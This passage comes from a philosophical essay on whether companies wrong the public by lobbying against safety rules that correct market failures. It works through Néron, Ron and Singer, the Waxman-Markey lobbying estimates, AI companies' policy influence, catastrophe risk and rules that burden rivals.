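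The last step of the argument depends on a duty not to obstruct just institutions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defended a stronger duty to comply with just institutions and to help establish new ones when this is not too burdensome. *The Law and Ethics of K Street* (Ostas 2007) starts from the fact that law involves the use of force, and connects lobbying to a duty to create just laws. The use of force matters even when a company only blocks a new law. If the neighbours of an unsafe plant tried to shut it down themselves, the police would remove them. Existing law protects the company's freedom to endanger them, so the company can hardly describe its campaign against the new law as a request to be left alone.

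If people had a claim against being put in any danger, ordinary activities would be forbidden. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and nobody asks the people under a flight path to consent to each aeroplane. The usual answer is that people may impose small risks on one another under fair rules from which everyone benefits. For example, drivers must have working brakes, and pedestrians benefit from driving because they also ride in cars. But this answer requires judging which risks are small enough and which rules are fair, and that judgment will inevitably depend partly on costs and benefits.

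Néron's argument gives no reason to fault a company for opposing the $120 million safeguard, which would have saved outsiders only $100 million, but the outsiders could still say that the company had no right to make them bear that risk for its convenience. On this view, a company may have to accept some safety rules that fail a cost-benefit test, at least if the danger is grave and the people in danger get nothing in return.

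The case is harder when the company persuades the legislature not to regulate the danger. If a legislature can accept a risk on behalf of its citizens, the company may have obtained their consent. This argument has some force if the company made its case honestly, but none if it misled the legislators, just as a patient's signature does not authorize an operation the surgeon lied about. A legislature also cannot consent for people it does not represent, such as foreigners, and a danger that crosses borders may threaten more foreigners than voters.

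### The social subcontract

In *The Social Subcontract*, Abraham Singer and Amit Ron (2023) base their account on democracy, whereas Heath bases his on efficiency. They compare companies to subcontractors. The public lets companies compete because competition uses resources well, and it leaves them to decide how to do the work, much as a builder leaves the wiring to an electrician. This permission resembles Néron's licence, but Singer and Ron identify more clearly who grants it and how. Only democratic procedures can make the arrangement legitimate, so a company that subverts those procedures undermines the basis of its own permission to compete.

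*Everyone's Business* (Ron and Singer 2024) concludes that the primary social responsibility of a business is to democracy. Ron and Singer do not expect companies to be public-spirited. Néron (2025) explains in a review of the book that companies must reflect on how they affect democratic life and publicly justify decisions that affect it. Lobbying can help legislators solve problems, but secret lobbying is a form of corruption even when it leaves the outcome unchanged, because it excludes citizens who do not know it is happening.

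In a 2020 paper, Ron and Singer had already rejected the two standards that people most often apply to lobbyists, truthfulness and service to the public interest. They instead adopted the political theorist Mark Warren's definition of corruption as "duplicitous exclusion". The definition requires both deceit and exclusion, because legislators exclude people from some meetings for good reasons and a lobbyist may tell a lie that shuts nobody out. Democracy suffers when someone shuts citizens out while pretending that they have a say. Nyberg (2026), in *Business, corruption, and democracy*, uses "corruption" still more broadly, for business influence that suppresses the representation of citizens.

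Ron and Singer ask for more than openness. Berkey (2025), in another review of *Everyone's Business*, reports that they see equal power among citizens as the spirit of democratic procedures. They therefore hold that those with disproportionate power must not use it to advance their own interests, at least where this would frustrate democratic values or the purposes for which the public empowered them. A large company could breach this duty even if it campaigned openly. Berkey finds their view plausible and calls its implications "quite radical".

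Néron doubts that companies can regulate themselves in this way. Their incentives and internal structure may shield them from the scrutiny that Ron and Singer want, and some may be hostile to democracy. That is a good reason not to rely on the duty as a safeguard, but companies can have the duty even if many would not fulfil it, just as people owe taxes even though tax evasion is common.

### Two test cases

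Suppose a company campaigns openly against a good safety law. It signs its own advertisements, publishes accurate cost estimates and spends $2 million, but the law passes on schedule. In a second case, a company secretly uses a front group to defeat a similar law. No accident ever happens, and the company retires the product after ten years, so nobody would have needed the law's protection.

| Argument | What it rules out | Open campaign that fails | Protection never needed |
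|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (Néron) | Trying to preserve a market failure | Wrong in its aim | Wrong if the danger was real |
| Consistency (Bowie, 1990) | Obstructing a decision left to others | Wrong | Wrong |
| Political equality | Outsized influence | Wrong if $2 million buys an outsized say | Wrong, partly because of the front group |
| Corporate citizenship | Putting private gain before the public good | Wrong if the motive was only to save money | Same |
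| Separation (Reich) | All corporate lobbying | Wrong, if executives have moral duties here | Same |
| Imposed risk | Obstructing people's protection from danger | Little or no wrong | Wrong if the danger was real |
| Social subcontract (Ron and Singer) | Secret or overpowering influence | Wrong only if overpowering | Wrong |

The failed campaign is a hard case for the argument from imposed risk, because the exposed people still got their law. But the campaign gave them a real chance of losing their protection, much as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still endangered the pedestrians he passed. Anyone who thinks a plant can wrong its neighbours in a year without an accident cannot dismiss that chance just because the campaign failed. A better defence than the campaign's failure is that the company argued honestly and left the legislature free to decide, which hardly counts as obstruction.

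The protection could have turned out to be unnecessary for two reasons. If the product carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster and no disaster occurred, the company still exposed people to the danger the law was meant to reduce, and it deserves no credit for their luck. Alternatively, scientists might later discover that the feared accident was physically impossible, so the law would have cost $30 million and prevented nothing. The company still acted wrongly if it did not care about a serious danger that the evidence pointed to at the time, but it is debatable whether it wronged the people it seemed to endanger. In either case, it wronged the citizens whom its front group deceived.

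Who is wronged also affects how a company can make amends. If it defeats a safety law and then installs the safeguard anyway, it gives the people near its own plant most of what the law would have given them. They may have little left to complain about, except that the company could change its mind. The citizens it shut out of the decision are no better off, because the company has still decided for them how much danger is acceptable.

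## What counts as blocking a rule, and how much harm it does

A company that secretly runs a front group to defeat a good safety law has clearly obstructed it. Most lobbying is harder to classify. Companies ask for amendments, for more time, or for a national law instead of a state one, and any of these requests could improve a rule or block it.

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would require independent fire tests for home batteries, because a fire in one flat can spread to neighbouring flats. A battery company could respond in several ways, all of which can be legitimate except lying.

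| Act | Legitimate version | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing the bill | The fire code already requires the same tests | The company just wants to avoid paying for the tests |
| Proposing an amendment | Let any accredited laboratory do the tests, not only the state's | Exempt small batteries, which are nearly all the company sells |
| Asking for delay | Start in a year, when more laboratories will be open | Wait for research that nobody is doing |
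| Asking for another level of government | Support a national bill with the same tests that is close to passing | Tell the state to leave it to the national government, and the national government to leave it to the states |
| Supplying technical information | Hand over all its fire data | Hand over data on new batteries only, which rarely catch fire |
| Funding candidates | Support a candidate for her views on schools | Pay for attacks on the bill's sponsor to frighten other legislators |
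| Misleading lawmakers | None | Warn that prices will double when the company expects a 2 percent rise |
| Staying silent while a trade association lobbies | A small member hears of the campaign only after it ends | A leading member funds the campaign and lets the association take the blame |

### Amendments, delay and other requests

An amendment entrenches a market failure to the extent that it removes protection without saving a comparable cost. Letting more laboratories run the tests saves money without making the neighbours less safe. Exempting most batteries also saves money, but the savings come from leaving the neighbours in danger.

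A series of amendments is harder to judge. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces a bill to make AI developers disclose their training data. Critics objected that disclosure could hinder competition and that some of the wording was vague. The Senate version added exceptions and let developers give general ranges instead of exact amounts of data. After further objections, legislators limited the bill to generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and to each system's original developer. The final law required only very general disclosures and had no provisions to enforce them. A company could fairly say that it was clarifying a definition if it asked for one of these changes, but not if it asked for all of them.

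Delay costs society money even if the bill eventually passes. If the fire tests would cost $10 million a year and prevent $40 million of damage, each year of waiting costs society $30 million. But if a shortage of laboratories would raise the cost of the first year's tests to $60 million, starting immediately would waste $20 million, and the company would be right to ask for a year's delay.

Requests to wait for better evidence are hard to assess when the industry produces much of the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that the companies that would face AI regulation also do much of the research on AI. It adds that a paper calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom did not disclose their industry affiliations. A company that asks for more evidence in good faith should be able to say what finding would change its mind, and should help independent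 researchers look for it.

When a company asks one government to leave a matter to another, the merit of the request depends on how likely the other government is to act. A national rule could spare companies from testing the same battery under fifty different state laws. But if nobody in the national legislature is working on one, a company that asks a state to leave the matter to the national government is in effect asking for no rule.

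Supplying information is the easiest kind of lobbying to defend. *Does Corporate Lobbying Benefit Society?* (Kaplan, Levy and colleagues, 2022) presents the cases for and against lobbying, and the case for it describes lobbyists as a "service bureau" for understaffed members of Congress. But a legislator who relies on a company for fire data may not realize that the company left out the old batteries. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes a former congressional staffer who thought companies liked to argue about technical details because they know far more about them than anyone else.

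Campaign money is the hardest to connect to a particular bill, because a politician votes on many. It can also have an effect before anybody spends it. If a legislator drops a bill for fear of campaign spending against them, there is no donation to trace. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its outlook and oppose those it considered hostile to technology. An expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

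### Trade associations

Companies often leave lobbying to a trade association, which represents a whole industry and depends on its members' fees. Anastasiadis, Moon and Humphreys (2018), in *Lobbying and the responsible firm*, call this part of a company's "political supply chain". They use "corporate lobbying" only for what a company's own officers do, because no single member fully controls what an association says. But a company can bear some responsibility for things it does not control. A clothing brand does, for example, if it knows that the factories that sew its shirts are dangerous and keeps buying from them.

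A member's responsibility depends on what it knows, how much it pays and whether the association would listen to it. Experts told Wei and colleagues that larger companies may have more control over what trade associations decide. One considered the appearance of industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence". If so, a large member's silence may help a campaign more than its fees do, because legislators will count the company among the bill's opponents. The company could easily correct that impression by writing to tell the legislature that the association does not speak for it.

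A small company that joined the association for the training courses is much less to blame. A company with no ties to the association is not lobbying when it stays silent. At most, it fails in the more demanding duty, which Néron defends, to support good rules.

### Bad aims and bad means

A company can do wrong in its aims or in its methods. Anastasiadis and colleagues similarly separate the content of lobbying from its process. If the fire tests are worth their cost, a campaign against them would have a bad aim even if it were open and accurate.

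Now suppose the bill requires a test that ruins good batteries and detects no faults. The company doubts that legislators will read a technical report, so it spreads a false story that the test releases poisonous gas. The bill fails, and the public is better off. The company has not entrenched a market failure, because the bill would not have corrected one. But it has wronged the legislators and voters it lied to, who were entitled to decide based on the facts. It has also given them reason to disbelieve the next company that warns them about a bad test.

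Honesty limits how much harm a company with a bad goal can do. Legislators who have accurate figures can see that a good bill is worth passing, so an honest opponent needs money, access or luck to defeat it, while a dishonest opponent may only need to be believed.

Many companies that fight good rules sincerely think the rules are bad. They may preserve a market failure without meaning to. How much they are to blame depends on how they formed the belief, since people readily believe things that save them money. One way to check whether a company believes its own cost estimate is to see if it uses the same estimate elsewhere. If it tells legislators that required tests will cost $50 million a year but tells its investors to expect $10 million, it probably does not believe the first figure.

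### The lobbying over the Waxman-Markey bill

Bills fail for many reasons, so it is hard to measure how much lobbying contributed. In 2019 the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode published what they believe is the first such estimate for a climate policy. They studied the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but its supporters gave up in the Senate in 2010, a few votes short. Meng writes in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that companies spent more than $700 million lobbying over the bill, roughly 14 percent of all US lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010.

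Lobbying records show how much a company spent on the bill, but often not whether it stood to gain or lose. Meng and Rode worked this out by comparing the company's share price with prices in a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would become law and the price of a bet reflected how likely they thought that was. If the shares tended to fall when the bill's chances rose, investors evidently expected the bill to hurt the company. For example, if a rise of 10 percentage points in the bill's chances caused the shares to fall by 0.5 percent, going from no chance to certain passage would cost the company about 5 percent of its value.

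The more companies stood to gain or lose, the more they spent on lobbying. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) lists General Electric among the expected winners, and Boeing, Ford, Marathon Oil and Walmart among the expected losers. The winners outspent the losers, but the losers had more influence per dollar, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from EPIC, the University of Chicago institute where Rode works. Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss that the losers may have organized better, gathered better information or gained from lobbying on related issues, but said they lacked the data to tell which.

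Meng and Rode estimated lobbying's effect on the bill with a model in which companies on both sides compete to change its chances. Lobbying reduced the chance of enactment from 55 percent to 42 percent, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Undermined by Lobbying*. Earlier research had put the climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion in 2018 dollars. Multiplying that by the 13-point drop gives an expected loss of about $60 billion, or more than $80 for each dollar that companies on both sides spent.

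The 13 points are the combined effect of lobbying for and against the bill. The opponents alone must have lowered its chances by more than that, because supporters' lobbying raised them. The $60 billion is the value of the climate damage, without subtracting what companies and their customers would have paid to cut emissions, so it measures the harm to outsiders rather than the net loss to society.

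The bill might have failed even without lobbying. The Democrats lost their filibuster-proof majority after Senator Ted Kennedy died, and President Obama gave priority to health care. On Meng and Rode's figures, the bill had a 45 percent chance of failing without lobbying and a 58 percent chance with it. If lobbying as a whole could only hurt the bill, the chance that it caused the bill to fail is 13 in 58, or slightly more than one in five.

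All these numbers depend on the two markets and the model. The bettors may have misjudged the bill's chances. If other news moved both markets at once, such as a change in the economic outlook, the method could wrongly attribute its effect to the bill. The 55 percent chance is the model's estimate for a world without lobbying, which nobody observed. The finding that opponents lobbied more effectively is probably more reliable than the exact size of the drop.

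Later research supports part of this picture. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, studied federal lobbying by US-listed companies from 2001 to 2025. The law does not require companies to disclose which side of a bill they are on, so they inferred each company's side mainly from whether its executives gave more to Republicans or to Democrats. This method will misclassify some companies, but its results agree fairly well with other measures of their positions. More carbon-intensive companies spent more on lobbying against climate policy, and the share prices of companies that lobbied against it rose around the time Waxman-Markey failed. That fits Meng and Rode's assumption that investors understood who would lose from the bill. Leippold and colleagues cite Meng and Rode's figure for the effect on the bill's chances, though they attribute the 13 points to opponents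 alone.

Kaplan and colleagues cite a large study in which lobbyists achieved no policy change more than 60 percent of the time. This suggests that lobbying often fails, but companies fighting a new rule want no change, and many of these cases may have been successes for the rule's opponents.

### One company's share of the harm

Responsibility is harder to assign when many companies lobby together. Suppose the fire tests would save neighbours $1 billion over the life of the law, and ten battery companies together reduce its chance of passing from 60 to 40 percent. Their campaign costs the neighbours $200 million in expectation. If any one company had stayed out, the chance would have been 40.5 percent, so each can say it cost the neighbours only $5 million. These amounts add up to $50 million, which leaves $150 million of the expected harm not attributed to any company.

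This can happen whenever each additional company adds less to a campaign than the one before. Meng's research centre, emLab, reports a related effect in the Waxman-Markey case, where each extra dollar a company spent on lobbying achieved less than the last.

It seems fairer to decide who should make amends by dividing the whole $200 million among the companies, which makes $20 million each if they lobbied equally. The $5 million may be enough for a company to decide whether to join. If joining would save the company $1 million, it would cost other people five times as much, and the fact that nine others are doing the same doesn't excuse that.

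A company that knowingly joins a campaign to defeat the bill shares responsibility for the result, even if the campaign would have succeeded without it. If the other nine companies have already secured enough votes, the tenth adds nothing to the danger. But each of the ten might be able to say this about the other nine, and the neighbours would still lose their protection because of what the companies did.

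The $60 billion Waxman-Markey estimate reflects lobbying by supporters as well as opponents, and some companies had more influence per dollar than others. The estimate therefore can't be used to work out what any one company owes. For example, it would be a mistake to charge a company that did 1 percent of the lobbying with 1 percent of the total, or $600 million.

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so a failed campaign is not capture, however bad its aim. That definition makes sense for judging the state of a country's laws. But a company whose campaign fails may still have put people at risk, like a drunk driver who gets home safely, though it has less damage to make up for.

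Some campaigns fail only in part. The law may pass a year late or with a large exemption, and legislators in the next state may decide that a similar bill is not worth the fight. By contrast, a letter that arrives after every legislator has decided puts nobody at risk, though it may reveal bad intent.

### How AI companies influence policy

The general studies of AI lobbying discussed here contain no comparable estimate, since they describe the channels of influence rather than measure their effects. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, mostly in the United States, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 interviews. It means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, for example by warning that regulation would help China win an AI race, or by offering voluntary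 commitments as a model for the law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9.

Agenda-setting is hard to classify as a way of fighting a bill because it often happens before a bill exists. A company that persuades legislators that a danger is imaginary may never have to oppose a rule against it. If the company knows the danger is real, this is also entrenchment, but it is much harder for outsiders to detect than a campaign against a published bill.

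Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak AI rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns instead that lawmakers in a hurry to regulate AI will rely on dominant companies' expertise and let them shape the rules. The two fears are compatible, since a company might fight a costly safety rule and support a licensing rule that burdens its smaller rivals more. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. Still, most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

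Only four experts in early 2024 considered donations and gifts an important channel, but the role of campaign money has probably grown since then. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, have since backed a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. This super PAC has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry.

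Birhane and colleagues also searched 100 news articles for signs of corporate influence over AI regulation and found 249 instances. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. These counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles drawn from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3 percent of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The list of tactics also includes breaking existing privacy and copyright laws, which is not lobbying. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

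Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments from companies and others on 40 requests and proposals about AI from US federal agencies. Companies cited less technical evidence than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society organizations gave more than twice as many citations as companies did, and trade associations gave 1.7 times as many. Trade associations also cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies rely on informal sources and leave legal and government material to their associations.

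A citation count does not measure how accurate a public comment is, and a company may have useful unpublished data. It may also save its most detailed arguments for private meetings with officials.

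## How to tell whether a rule corrects an externality

The duty not to block corrective rules covers only rules that would correct a market failure at acceptable cost. A company can argue from careful evidence and still be wrong about whether a bill meets that test. The question would be hard even for a manager with nothing to gain, and the manager who has to answer it usually has pay that depends on profits and gets information from colleagues in the same position.

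### When market failures offset each other

Heath's imperatives deal with one market failure at a time. Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, uses the oil industry to show how this can mislead. Oil producers have held prices above the competitive level for much of the industry's history, first through Standard Oil's monopoly and since the 1970s through OPEC, a cartel of oil-exporting countries. These high prices are a market failure, because people go without oil they value at more than it costs to produce. But burning oil damages the climate, and the price leaves that damage out, so oil would be too cheap if producers competed freely. The two failures partly cancel out. Bennett thinks that if the producers had refused on ethical grounds to form a cartel, the result would probably have been worse.

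Suppose a barrel of oil costs $40 to produce and burning it does $30 of damage, so the efficient price is $70. A cartel that charges $60 comes closer to the efficient price than competing producers who charge $40. A law that broke up the cartel would do harm, unless the legislature also taxed the damage. If the cartel charged $120, the same law would probably help. A manager deciding whether to oppose the law would need to know the size of both market failures, and the climate damage from a barrel is much harder to measure than its price.

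This is an instance of the problem of the second best, and Heath thinks critics make too much of it. In a reply that Bennett quotes, he compares them to medical students who have memorized the symptoms of exotic diseases and then see those diseases everywhere. Their teachers tell them to "think horses, not zebras" when they hear hoofbeats. Heath says that pollution is almost always bad, and so is price fixing. Bennett agrees that the advice is often sound, but he points out that the oil industry, which is hardly an exotic case, combines the two failures Heath names.

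For lobbying, Heath's reply is most useful as a rule about the burden of proof. Suppose a company that makes home batteries opposes mandatory fire tests, arguing that they would raise prices and lead some households to buy petrol generators, whose fumes kill more people than battery fires do. This is a proper second-best argument because it identifies the other market failure and outsiders can check it against sales and accident figures. A company that says only that regulation can backfire gives legislators nothing to check, and they can reasonably keep assuming that a rule against a serious danger does some good.

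### More than one efficient outcome

Bennett's other problem would remain even if managers knew everything. He imagines a fizzy drinks company with enough market power to choose its prices. Some of its customers drink more than they would like to in the long run, and would welcome a higher price that helped them cut down. Others are happy with their habits and just want cheaper drinks. Both a high and a low price may be Pareto-efficient, since moving from one to the other makes somebody worse off. The manager therefore cannot use Pareto efficiency to decide which customers to favour. The manager could instead use a cost-benefit test, which adds up gains and losses, or follow Rawls and favour whoever is worst off, but choosing between those tests is a moral decision.

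Bennett thinks that managers in a democracy should not make such decisions alone, but should look for guidance in its laws and public debate. If a government is trying to reduce obesity, the drinks company should go along with it, even if the company could argue that doing something else would be more efficient. Laws give a single authoritative answer, but they don't cover most of the questions a company faces. Public debate is more detailed, but it doesn't end in a vote that settles the question.

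Bennett's main example is a campaign that Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, began in 2015 against Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, then the only makers of a pneumonia vaccine. Countries such as Jordan were too rich to qualify for the discounts the poorest countries received, but too poor to pay the full price for every child. The companies eventually agreed to let humanitarian organizations buy the vaccine at the lowest global price. Bennett admits they gave in to pressure rather than welcoming guidance.

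The proposal is much harder to apply to lobbying. When a manager is deciding whether to oppose a bill, the legislature has not yet made its decision, and the company's own campaign may affect it. Waiting for the vote does not help, because if the company helped defeat the bill, the defeat is poor evidence that the public accepts the danger. Bennett makes the related point that legislators may disapprove of conduct but have decided against a law forbidding it because they expected resistance.

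Public opinion is also a poor guide if the company has paid to shape it. Bennett notes that tobacco and fossil fuel companies, among others, have funded front groups to oppose genuine campaigners. He argues that managers who want to learn from public debate must at least avoid distorting it.

A manager can still get some guidance from decisions that the company did not influence. If a legislature has long required chemical plants to spend up to $10 million for each death they prevent, a battery company has little basis for calling a rule that costs $2 million per death excessive. Separating questions of fact from questions of value also helps. The company may know more than anyone else about what a safeguard would cost, and it should share that knowledge, but the public should decide how much danger the neighbours should accept in return for cheaper batteries.

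Taken strictly, this would limit a company to giving evidence. Bennett does see the manager's role in public debate about the company's duties as listening rather than advocating. That seems too strict when a bill is ruinous and pointless, because legislators who hear the facts may still vote for it if nobody argues against it.

### When the rule costs more than it saves

In the worked example, the safeguard would cost $30 million and halve a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $200 billion. That would save outsiders $100 million in expected losses, so the safeguard was well worth requiring.

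If the cost rose to $130 million, the rule would cost $30 million more than it saves, so a company that opposed it would no longer be entrenching a market failure.

The table shows what happens if the company spends $2 million on lobbying to lower the law's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Cost of the safeguard | Net benefit of the rule | Company's gain from lobbying | Outsiders' loss from lobbying | Effect of lobbying on society |
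|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 4 | 20 | −16 |
| 105 | −5 | 19 | 20 | −1 |
| 130 | −30 | 24 | 20 | 4 |

If the rule costs $105 million, it is slightly wasteful. But the company spends $2 million on lobbying to avoid an expected $1 million of waste, so the campaign still leaves society worse off. The company gains from lobbying in all three cases, so legislators cannot tell from its opposition whether the rule is good or bad.

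The company also has a reason to believe the highest figure. Suppose its engineers think the safeguard could cost from $30 million to $130 million, depending on how long it delays the release, and their best guess is $80 million. At $80 million, the rule is worth having. A manager who gives legislators only the top of the range makes a good rule look bad without stating a figure that anyone could call false. The bill's sponsors do not pay for the safeguard, so they may underestimate its cost, and the result could be the kind of government failure that worries Jaworski.

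### Rare catastrophes

The risk of an accident is usually even more uncertain than the cost of the safeguard. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 500, the safeguard saves outsiders $200 million, and the law is worth passing even at a cost of $130 million. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the safeguard saves them only $10 million, and the law isn't worth passing even at a cost of $30 million.

Experience may not show which estimate is right. Suppose companies have already released 50 similar products without an accident. The chance of that record would be about 90 percent if the risk were 1 in 500, and more than 99 percent if it were 1 in 10,000, so the record is only weak evidence for the lower figure. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, with the usual 95 percent confidence, would take about 3,000 releases without an accident. The products would also have to be much alike, which is rarely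 true when a technology changes quickly.

An estimate that a manager thinks is probably wrong can still account for most of the safeguard's value. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that the risk is 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the pessimists are right and it is 1 in 100. The safeguard is then worth about $109 million on average, nearly all of it because of the pessimists' estimate, and the $130 million version is not quite worth its cost. If she gives the pessimists a 15 percent chance instead, the safeguard is worth about $159 million, and that version is worth its cost. No evidence is likely to show whether 10 or 15 percent is right.

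The same arithmetic can make a bad rule look good, because anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster and giving it a small chance. A safeguard may also work less well than expected. If this one cut the original 1-in-1,000 risk by a tenth instead of a half, it would save outsiders only $20 million. It might also do harm by delaying a product that prevents deaths. Honest people with the same evidence can therefore disagree about whether a law against a rare catastrophe is worth passing.

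Endörfer and Larue propose a narrower duty, which forbids exploiting market failures only when they foreseeably cause significant harm. This duty faces the same difficulty, because people who disagree about whether the risk is 1 in 500 or 1 in 10,000 will probably also disagree about whether the harm is foreseeable.

This does not entitle a company to assume that the danger isn't real. If the company is wrong, other people suffer most of the loss, and nobody can undo a catastrophe. An unnecessary law wastes some of the company's and its customers' money until the legislature repeals it, which can take years. When the evidence is balanced, this difference is a good reason to accept a cheap precaution, but a weaker reason to accept one that would end the product.

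Because of this uncertainty, a company's critics cannot prove entrenchment just by showing that the company opposed a safety law. Entrenchment is hardest to prove for the rarest and worst disasters, where it would also do the most harm.

### Rules that burden rivals

A company's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is good, because a rule can raise a company's costs and still increase its profits if it hurts competitors more.

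In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard (2020) models two companies that make the same product and lobby over how strict a climate rule should be. A company gains from a stricter rule if it raises the rival's cost per unit by more than twice as much as its own. Suppose each company sells 10 units at $10 and has no costs, so each earns $100. A rule then adds $1 per unit to the cleaner company's costs and $3 to the dirtier one's. With the model's simple demand curve, the price rises to about $11.33. The cleaner company's profit rises to about $107, and the dirtier one's falls to about $69. The cleaner company would therefore pay up to about $7 to get the rule passed, even if it didn't care about the climate.

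Several companies that took sides on the Waxman-Markey climate bill fit this pattern. Alcoa, an aluminium producer with long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, supported the bill. Its competitor Noranda, which relied on a utility that burned mostly coal, lobbied against it and publicly threatened to move to Mexico. Kennard also describes the electricity company Xcel, which opposed a renewable energy standard that Colorado voters approved in 2004. Xcel then found that the standard was harder on its competitors' older gas plants, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one.

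Kennard tested the idea on publicly traded US companies and found that those with more competitors in coal-dependent areas were more likely to lobby for the bill. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of such competitors was associated with a likelihood of supportive lobbying about 70 percent above the usual rate. Whether the company's own area depended on coal made little difference. As Kennard notes, these are correlations, and they do not prove that rivalry caused the support.

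Such lobbying can do good. Grey (2018), in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, writes that DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, fought limits on them for decades, then abruptly called for a complete global phase-out in March 1988. It had already invested in substitutes, which gave it an advantage over its European rivals, and Grey thinks profit was probably one of its motives. Many people regard DuPont's reversal as the turning point in protecting the ozone layer.

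In Grey's model, two identical companies first decide whether to invest in a clean technology and then lobby over a tax on emissions. One company may invest and push for a high tax to take customers from the other. If the government values a dollar of political contributions a quarter as much as a dollar of public welfare, and customers buy the same total amount at any price, the tax is a third higher than the damage from the emissions. This is wasteful because the clean company gets more than its efficient share of the market. But without the prospect of such a tax, perhaps neither company would have invested. Grey proves that, in this model, society gains overall whenever lobbying causes the switch to clean technology, at least if demand does not respond much to price.

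Grey admits that the model's predictions are often wrong, since polluting industries frequently oppose regulation together. Companies may collude through their trade associations, or those likely to gain from regulation may be too small and poorly connected to lobby effectively.

Alcoa and DuPont gained because their competitors did more damage or had done less to prevent it. *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026) studies an advantage that comes from size instead. Many rules impose a fixed cost, such as a testing laboratory or a team of lawyers, that is about the same for large and small companies. A $500,000 bill can bankrupt a company with $2 million in revenue but has little effect on a very large one. If small competitors close, the survivors divide up their customers. In 2009, for example, Philip Morris supported a law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration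 authority over tobacco, while smaller cigarette makers fought it. Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after the company's main brand.

Macedoni and Weinberger used machine learning to classify more than 20,000 US lobbying reports by whether the company wanted stricter or looser regulation. A simple search for words like "support" would have misled them, because a company may support a resolution to block an environmental rule. In a summary for ProMarket magazine, they report that companies at the 75th percentile of sales are 12 points more likely to support stricter rules than companies at the 25th, if capital is held constant. The pattern is strongest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs are mostly fixed. Companies with a lot of specialized equipment tend to oppose regulation because adapting is expensive for them.

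These results cover only reports that reveal a position. Among the roughly 1,800 such reports classified by hand for Macedoni and Weinberger's 2024 draft, supporters of stricter rules outnumbered opponents by more than three to one. That may only be because companies are less willing to put opposition in writing.

A rule that burdens rivals is suspect when the burden does not match the harm they do. A coal-powered smelter pays more under a carbon price than a hydroelectric one because it does more damage. Paperwork is a greater burden for a small cigarette company than for Philip Morris only because the company is small. If Philip Morris wants the law because the paperwork burdens its rivals, it is rent seeking, and it breaks Heath's imperative against asking the state for protection from competition.

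Some fixed costs are unavoidable, however. A fire test may cost a small battery maker as much as a large one, and the small maker's batteries may burn just as fiercely. The test could still be worth requiring, but legislators should ask whether a shared laboratory would protect neighbours equally well for less money.

### Whether a selfish motive matters

In *Virtuous Capture*, Wansley (2015) thinks reformers should deliberately use selfish motives. Regulatory capture usually harms the public, but Wansley argues that it can be good if the companies involved profit from a rule the public needs. For example, fossil fuel companies may be able to block a carbon tax, but a legislature could subsidize clean energy companies, which would grow and later lobby for the tax to gain an advantage.

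The fossil fuel companies could try to block the subsidy too, but Wansley gives several reasons why they might fail. Their managers and shareholders may focus too much on the short term to worry about a distant threat. An industry that is powerful in national politics may be weak in some states. Stopping a subsidy for somebody else also takes more influence than stopping a tax on oneself.

Wansley expects virtuous capture to be rare, because the benefits must outweigh the cost of the subsidy, the cost of lobbying on both sides, and the flaws of a rule that suits its sponsors better than it suits the public. One might object that legislators should vote for good policies rather than create lobbies for later ones. He replies that the founders of Social Security and Medicare, the US pension and health insurance programmes for the elderly, did something similar. They gave benefits to rich and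 poor alike so that a broad group of voters would defend the programmes.

Wansley's argument is about what reformers may do, and a company might still deserve criticism for supporting a good rule only to hurt its rivals. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. The shopkeeper earns no moral praise, but the customers have nothing to complain about. Similarly, DuPont's hope of selling substitutes did not harm the people whom the ozone layer protects from skin cancer. The duty not to preserve a market failure concerns what a company does to other people, so a company can fulfil it for selfish reasons. By the same reasoning, a company that opposes the $130 million safeguard only to save money is not entrenching a market failure. Theorists of corporate citizenship do judge motives and would be less forgiving of both companies.

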